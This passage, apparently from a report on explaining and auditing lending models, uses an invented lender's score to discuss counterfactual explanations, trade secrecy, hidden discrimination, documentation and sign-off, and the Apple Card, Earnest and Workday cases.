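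The dispute matters little to someone refused by a fully automated system, because she can already rely on the GDPR. It matters more when people make decisions with a model's help. Organisations also have to work out for themselves what an adequate explanation looks like. A business manual written for the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) notes that Article 86 contains no detailed instructions on how to comply.

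### Hidden assumptions in useful advice

Even a correct counterfactual can be bad advice. Suppose the applicant who scored 75 learns that a payment record of 7.5 would bring approval. She moves to a cheaper flat so that she can pay her bills on time, and her payment record rises to 7.5. But the move resets her years at the address to zero, so her score is 75 again.

Barocas and colleagues describe this problem as a mismatch between inputs and actions. The lender's explanation assumed that she could change one input while the other stayed the same. If she stays at her address for two years and her payment record rises by only half a point, she scores 65 + 25 = 90. She could not have learned this from either of the lender's two suggestions.

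The software also assumes how changes in different inputs compare, usually based on the spread of values in the training data. One lender's software may treat an extra $5,000 of income as equivalent to another year in the same job, while another lender's may require $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for her.

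The advice also doesn't account for the rest of the applicant's life. If a lender recommends staying longer in the same job, she might turn down a new one with better health insurance. Following the advice could help her get a loan but leave her worse off overall.

Finally, such advice assumes that the model stays the same, that raising an input always moves the score in the same direction, and that the model gives only yes-or-no answers. By the time the applicant has spent three more years at her address, the lender may have retrained its model and raised the pass mark. Even if she is approved, the loan may have a higher interest rate than she wanted.

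Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by the lawyer Sandra Wachter and others to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to approve her even if its model had since changed. This would make the advice much more reliable. It could also require the lender to make loans that newer evidence suggests borrowers will not repay, so lenders would probably want the promise to expire.

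Another remedy is to offer the applicant several routes to approval and let her choose. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that a varied set will often be more informative than the single closest alternative. But the lender still has to choose which routes to include. To choose well, it would need to know about her health, family and career plans, and collecting that information would invade her privacy.

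Realistic advice can also put other customers' privacy at risk. Bhatt and colleagues found that plausible counterfactuals were hard to generate, and that many methods returned the closest training example with a different outcome, which in lending would be a real customer's file.

Barocas and colleagues recommend that lenders disclose how they choose the reasons they give applicants. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client, and studying what people do after receiving an explanation. Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, since the hypothetical lender could add one sentence saying that it compared the applicant with people who barely passed.

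### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies often give two reasons for telling applicants less: competitors could copy the model, and applicants could learn to manipulate it. The first concern is real for a simple score. The applicant's two counterfactuals show that someone with a payment record of 7.5 and three years at the address would just pass, and so would someone with a record of 6 and six years. Anyone who guesses that the score is a weighted sum can draw a line through those two points and work out the whole approval rule:

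2P + Z ≥ 18

This is the same as 10P + 5Z ≥ 90. Recovering a model with hundreds of inputs would take far more explanations, but an online tool that lets people try different values could supply them.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country cannot fix the outcome in advance for every case. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting it and decides how much that person may see, which may be only part of it.

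Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold a short explanation. The applicant mainly needs to know which of her data affected the decision, whether those data were correct, and what would have changed the result. A company can usually tell her that without publishing its formula.

The risk of manipulation depends on which input the explanation reveals. If an applicant learns that late payments count, the obvious response is to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. If she learns that years at an address count, she might keep using her parents' address after moving out, which would raise her score without making her any more likely to repay. The lender could check addresses more carefully instead of keeping the input secret. A validator should treat it as a weakness if a model works only while applicants don't know what it measures.

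Neither concern justifies hiding the model from its reviewers. They can examine the formula and all the test results under a duty of confidentiality, like the one that binds the staff of a European data protection authority.

### Why neither kind can replace the other

A discriminatory model can produce accurate reasons. Suppose the invented lender secretly adds ten points for everyone in group A. An applicant from group B with a payment record of 6 and four years at the address scores 80, and the lender refuses her. An otherwise identical applicant from group A would score 90 and be approved. In its letter, the lender tells her that one more point on her payment record would have been enough for approval. That is true, but being in group A would also have been enough.

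Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactual explanations are especially likely to hide such a problem, because they favour inputs that people can change easily. They could persuade someone that she controlled an outcome that depended on her race. A reviewer would find the ten points immediately by reading the formula or running a flip test.

The original score gives nobody extra points, but even accurate letters to all 600 people the lender refused in group B would not show the gap in approval rates.

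A model can also pass every check and still give someone the wrong decision. Suppose the applicant who scored 75 has lived in the same building for seven years, but the lender's database restarted the count when she changed flats three years ago. With the correct figure she would have scored 60 + 35 = 95, and the lender would have approved her.

A validator could have estimated how often such errors occur, but could not have found this one before the applicant applied. The applicant could spot it at once if the letter said "three years at your current address". If the letter said only "length of residence", the error would be much easier to miss. European applicants can also request the data under a separate part of Article 15.

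The table sorts the facts about the invented lender by who can use them.

| Fact | Use to the applicant | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The lender recorded P as 6 and Z as 3 | Lets her check for mistakes | Little, unless the auditor is sampling files for errors |
| P of 7.5 or Z of 6 would have brought approval | Suggests what to do next | Little on its own |
| The lender compared her with people who just passed | Helps her interpret the reasons | Shows how the lender chooses reasons for everyone |
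| The lender approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B | May support a complaint, but doesn't explain her refusal | Measures the disparity |
| Years at address account for 15 of the 20 points between the groups' average scores | Same as above | Shows which input to investigate |
| How well the score predicts repayment without Z | Very little | Needed to judge whether the lender can justify using Z |

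Letters to applicants can still help an auditor who reads many of them together. Suppose the letters gave years at the address as the main reason for 30% of refusals in group A (120 of 400) and 60% in group B (360 of 600). The auditor would have good reason to investigate that input, even without access to the formula. She would also need to ask which comparison the lender used, because comparing everyone with the average approved applicant would have made payment record the main reason in many of the same letters.

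## Signing off, and what the record proves

At the end of a check, someone has to decide whether the organisation may use the model. That person is often an executive who ran none of the tests and has to rely on a file other people wrote. Years later, a regulator or judge may read the same file to find out what the organisation knew.

### What goes into the file

The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) recommends clear responsibilities, an inventory of models and adequate documentation, but does not prescribe a format. The table shows what a file on the invented lender's score, 10P + 5Z, might contain.

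| Item | Entry for the invented lender |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Approve or refuse personal loans; not for setting interest rates |
| Inputs | Payment record (P) and years at address (Z), with the source of each and the name of the person who proposed it |
| Explanation settings | Interventional SHAP, all 2,000 applicants as the baseline, chosen before the first run |
| Tests run | Every test, including those that found nothing |
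| Findings | The gap between the groups and the inputs that contribute to it |
| Alternatives rejected | 10P + 2.5Z, with the reason and the name of whoever rejected it |
| Open limits | No test by age or sex; no repayment data for refused applicants |
| Triggers for a new check | Retraining, a new input, a new pass mark, or an adverse impact ratio below 0.60 in any quarter |
| Decision | The executive's name, the date, and any advice the executive overruled |

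The file should include tests that found nothing. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a clean result came from the only test run or was the best of twenty results.

The findings are the easiest part to overstate. An entry that keeps to its evidence might read:

> The score approved 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. If future applicants resemble these, the gap in approval rates will probably be between 16 and 24 percentage points. Years at the address account for 15 points of the 20-point gap between the groups' average scores. We did not measure how much of the gap in approval rates they cause. Halving their weight reduced the gap in average scores to 12.5 points and the AUC from 0.75 to 0.74. We have not yet compared approval rates under the two scores.

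The range of 16 to 24 points reflects the sample size. The standard error of the gap is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% range runs about twice that far on either side of 20.

SHAP values cannot show that the score does not discriminate, though a careless author might have written that SHAP analysis confirmed this. From the longer entry, the executive also knows to ask next for the approval rates under 10P + 2.5Z.

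### Who decides in practice

Black and colleagues provide the most detailed account of how US lenders make these decisions. They approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organisations, for up to an hour each. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. Firms usually rate each model by risk first, and models that approve or price loans get the most thorough tests.

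The fair lending team can advise against a model, but business executives decide whether to use it. One engineer said that company policy allowed an executive to reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. A bank lawyer did not think regulators expected lenders to make unprofitable decisions.

Executives and modelling teams also strongly influence how much accuracy a firm will give up for a smaller gap. Few firms had a fixed rule, so the staff responsible for model performance and those responsible for fair lending had to argue over it each time. One vendor, who called this question "the source of half of my misery in life", had heard modellers object to a change of 0.000001 in AUC. A former regulator had seen several companies refuse any loss of performance.

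Another vendor pointed out that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A lender that accepts that much decline through neglect seems to have little reason to reject a fairer model over a smaller loss in performance. Recording the acceptable loss in the file before the search for fairer models begins would make such an inconsistency visible.

### The wall between developers and testers

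Many lenders let only the second line, the team that reviews models, see data on applicants' race or sex. They fear that a developer with this data might use it in the model, which could be disparate treatment. At some firms, developers cannot see the test results either. One engineer said that after a bad result, developers "would just be told to change the model" without learning how.

For the invented lender, this would waste the most useful part of the check. The reviewers would know that years at the address account for most of the gap in average scores, but the developer would know only that the score had failed and might start by changing the payment record. Interviewees described slow exchanges of this kind, and one engineer left a company partly because the second line was reluctant to talk to developers.

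Some firms have begun to relax the separation. In one arrangement, the first line finishes its best model, formally ends that stage and only then tests for disparate impact. Another lender gives developers an automatic tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race, but limits how often they may use it.

The limit exists because repeated answers can reveal the hidden data. Suppose a developer at the invented lender submits a trial model that approves everyone except one applicant. If the tool reports an approval rate of 100% for group A and 99.9% for group B, the developer knows that the applicant belongs to group B. The limit also makes it harder to adjust a model until it looks fair on one set of applicants.

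But a low limit also prevents a thorough search for a fairer model. A few interviewees described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. One engineer's legal and compliance departments had approved a search that used group data only to compare finished models. Most interviewees still relied mainly on drop-one analysis, although several thought it no longer worked for complex models.

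### Why lenders do the work

Interviewees said that supervision drove fair lending work more than anything else. Financial regulators inspect lenders routinely, while the US employment regulator mostly waits for complaints. A lawyer at one lender worried more about an unpleasant examination than about a lawsuit, and said the firm wouldn't do the review without the legal risk.

Examinations also influence what lenders write down. When a model has a disparate impact and the lender wants to use it anyway, staff often prepare a memo for the regulator. It describes the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results, and explains why the lender did not adopt any fairer alternative it found. One interviewee with experience as both a regulator and an engineer said that many institutions mainly want to be able to show that they searched for fairer alternatives. By contrast, one lender often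 skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify those models as common practice.

A memo can therefore be accurate and still provide little evidence that the lender searched seriously. A reader can learn more from how many alternatives the lender built, how they differed and how much accuracy it was willing to lose.

Black and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and interviewed no one from smaller institutions or state regulators. People may also have described their employers' practices too favourably or left out legally sensitive details. The conclusion about supervision comes from what participants believed about their firms' motives, not from a comparison of similar lenders with and without examinations. It is still credible because lawyers, engineers and vendors gave similar accounts, and few had a reason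 to say they did their work reluctantly.

The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. Before removing it, the agency had announced in a memo that it would stop supervising lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. If lenders ran the tests mainly because of supervision, some will probably run fewer.

### Independence from the developer

A developer who explains a model usually chooses the tool, the settings and the cases that reviewers see. Even an honest developer can favour choices that make the model look sensible. Explanations can also be made to hide a model's non-compliance. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* cites research in which explanations gave the false impression that a system was free of bias. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the developer does not control.

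The first safeguard is to fix the settings before anyone sees a result. For SHAP, these include the version of the method, the baseline, the number of samples and the grouping of inputs. The reviewer should also decide in advance what would count as a failure. If a setting turns out to be unsuitable, the file should contain the results from both the old and new settings, with the reason for the change.

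Reviewers also need direct access to the model and data, so they can choose and run their own cases without going through the developer. They should confirm that the model they tested is the one the lender will use. A simple way to do this is to record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. A supplier may refuse to hand over its model, but a buyer can make the right to run test cases a condition of the contract.

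As a further check, someone with no part in the project can repeat the main calculations from the original data. If the invented lender reports a gap of 20 percentage points, the outsider should get exactly 20 from the same decisions, though a different sample of applicants might reasonably give 17 or 23. Agreement on the same data rules out arithmetic errors and selective reporting, but not faults in the data itself.

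These safeguards take time, and one lawyer told Black and colleagues that explaining a model to a separate team already took a lot of time. A lender with many models could reserve replication for those that approve or price loans. Putting reviewers in a separate department isn't enough by itself, because under SR 26-2 the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on organisational structure.

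### What regulators have looked for

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination against women, but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

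The bank's records and explanations supported its case, but the department also tested the outcomes itself, with a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed applicants, and asked the bank to explain its decisions about people who had complained. In each case the bank could identify the reasons, such as income, debts or missed payments, and they appeared consistent with its policy. The department noted that the bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of the model and prevent disparate impacts.

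The department found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. This is good evidence against disparate treatment but weaker evidence about disparate impact. The invented lender would pass the same comparison despite its 20-point gap in approval rates. Someone would have to check separately whether the lender could justify using each characteristic that the comparison held equal.

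A regulator can also treat the absence of tests as a violation. On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The full agreement, her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains her allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted no violation.

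Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard for refinancing student loans included the average default rate at the applicant's college. According to the Attorney General, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. People had chosen the scorecard's inputs and weights by hand, so anyone at Earnest with access to it could have read exactly what it did. But the company had allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact.

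Under Earnest's policy, its compliance officer was supposed to receive a written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy. The Attorney General alleged that no employee ever sent one. When a drop-down menu didn't include the reason for a refusal, staff allegedly picked another, so some rejected applicants received false explanations.

Besides paying $2.5 million, Earnest had to create the kind of record it had lacked:

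- an inventory of its lending models, with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results
- fair lending tests every year, and again after trigger events such as a model update, a credible complaint from an employee or new regulatory guidance
- records of each automated decision, kept for four years
- methods to ensure that it used interpretable models and gave accurate reasons for refusals
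- a report to the Attorney General on its compliance, followed by annual reports for three years

No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement is weak evidence of what the law requires, though it is better evidence of what a state investigator will ask for. The agreement also specifies that it is not an approval of Earnest's practices, so the company can't use it as proof that its models are lawful.

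### When testing creates evidence

A firm that tests its model may find a problem, decide not to fix it and later have to give the results to someone who sues. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal obligation could increase a firm's legal risk. Firms have two main ways to keep test results confidential, and both have drawbacks.

Regulation B protects some tests that lenders run on themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* requires the test to be voluntary. Under the agency's *Comment for 1002.15*, if the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the protection. The Federal Reserve (1997) said the purpose was to assure lenders that evidence they produced voluntarily would not be used against them.

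The protection covers only tests that create information a lender could not get from its loan or application files, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. Comparing approval rates in past applications normally does not create such information, so this rule would not protect most of the statistical checks in a model's file. It also would not cover tests that a government authority requires, which probably include those in the Earnest settlement.

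The other way is attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential when their purpose is legal advice. A ruling in the lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software, shows how far the privilege can extend. The job applicants who sued asked for the data, code and results from the company's bias tests. They argued that privilege protects conversations with lawyers but not facts, and that test code is engineering work.

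On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice, and that the company had never submitted the data to a regulator. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, adds that the judge held the test data, code and results all privileged, because lawyers' choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can reveal their legal thinking. Workday did not claim privilege over raw applicant data. The trial judge let the ruling stand on 24 June.

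The applicants did get some related evidence. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so the judge ordered it to hand over workforce reports it had prepared for federal agencies. She considered these relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities.

The ruling settled a dispute over access to evidence. It did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates, and other courts need not follow it. The judge found that Workday had not lost the privilege by mentioning its tests in a public fact sheet. A company can't use results it keeps secret to prove that its model is fair, but Houston Harbaugh warns that if it cites favourable results in its defence, it may have to disclose the data behind them.

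Secrecy also makes it harder to fix a model. Workday restricted its results to people who needed them for legal advice, and a similar restriction at a lender could keep developers from learning what was wrong. Houston Harbaugh suggests running separate tests for legal advice and for regulatory compliance. This may protect the privilege, but the compliance file might then leave out the most worrying results. A regulator who receives such a file should ask whether the company ran other tests.

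The lawsuit now depends partly on a more basic question, whether Workday's AI scored the people who are suing. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and in November Workday asked the judge to stop them from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored them. Complete logs of which applicants each tool had scored could help settle the question.

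California now requires employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The rules, in force since October 2025, also give employers a reason to test for bias. They don't require testing, but they make tests, or the lack of them, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Bloomberg Government describes this effect in the title *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*.

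An employer in California may therefore have to choose between keeping its tests secret and using them in its defence. A single old test may not help. CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* explains that the quality, scope, date and results of the tests matter, as does the employer's response to the results. If an employer's test found a problem and an executive chose to use the model anyway, the executive's reasons become part of the evidence.
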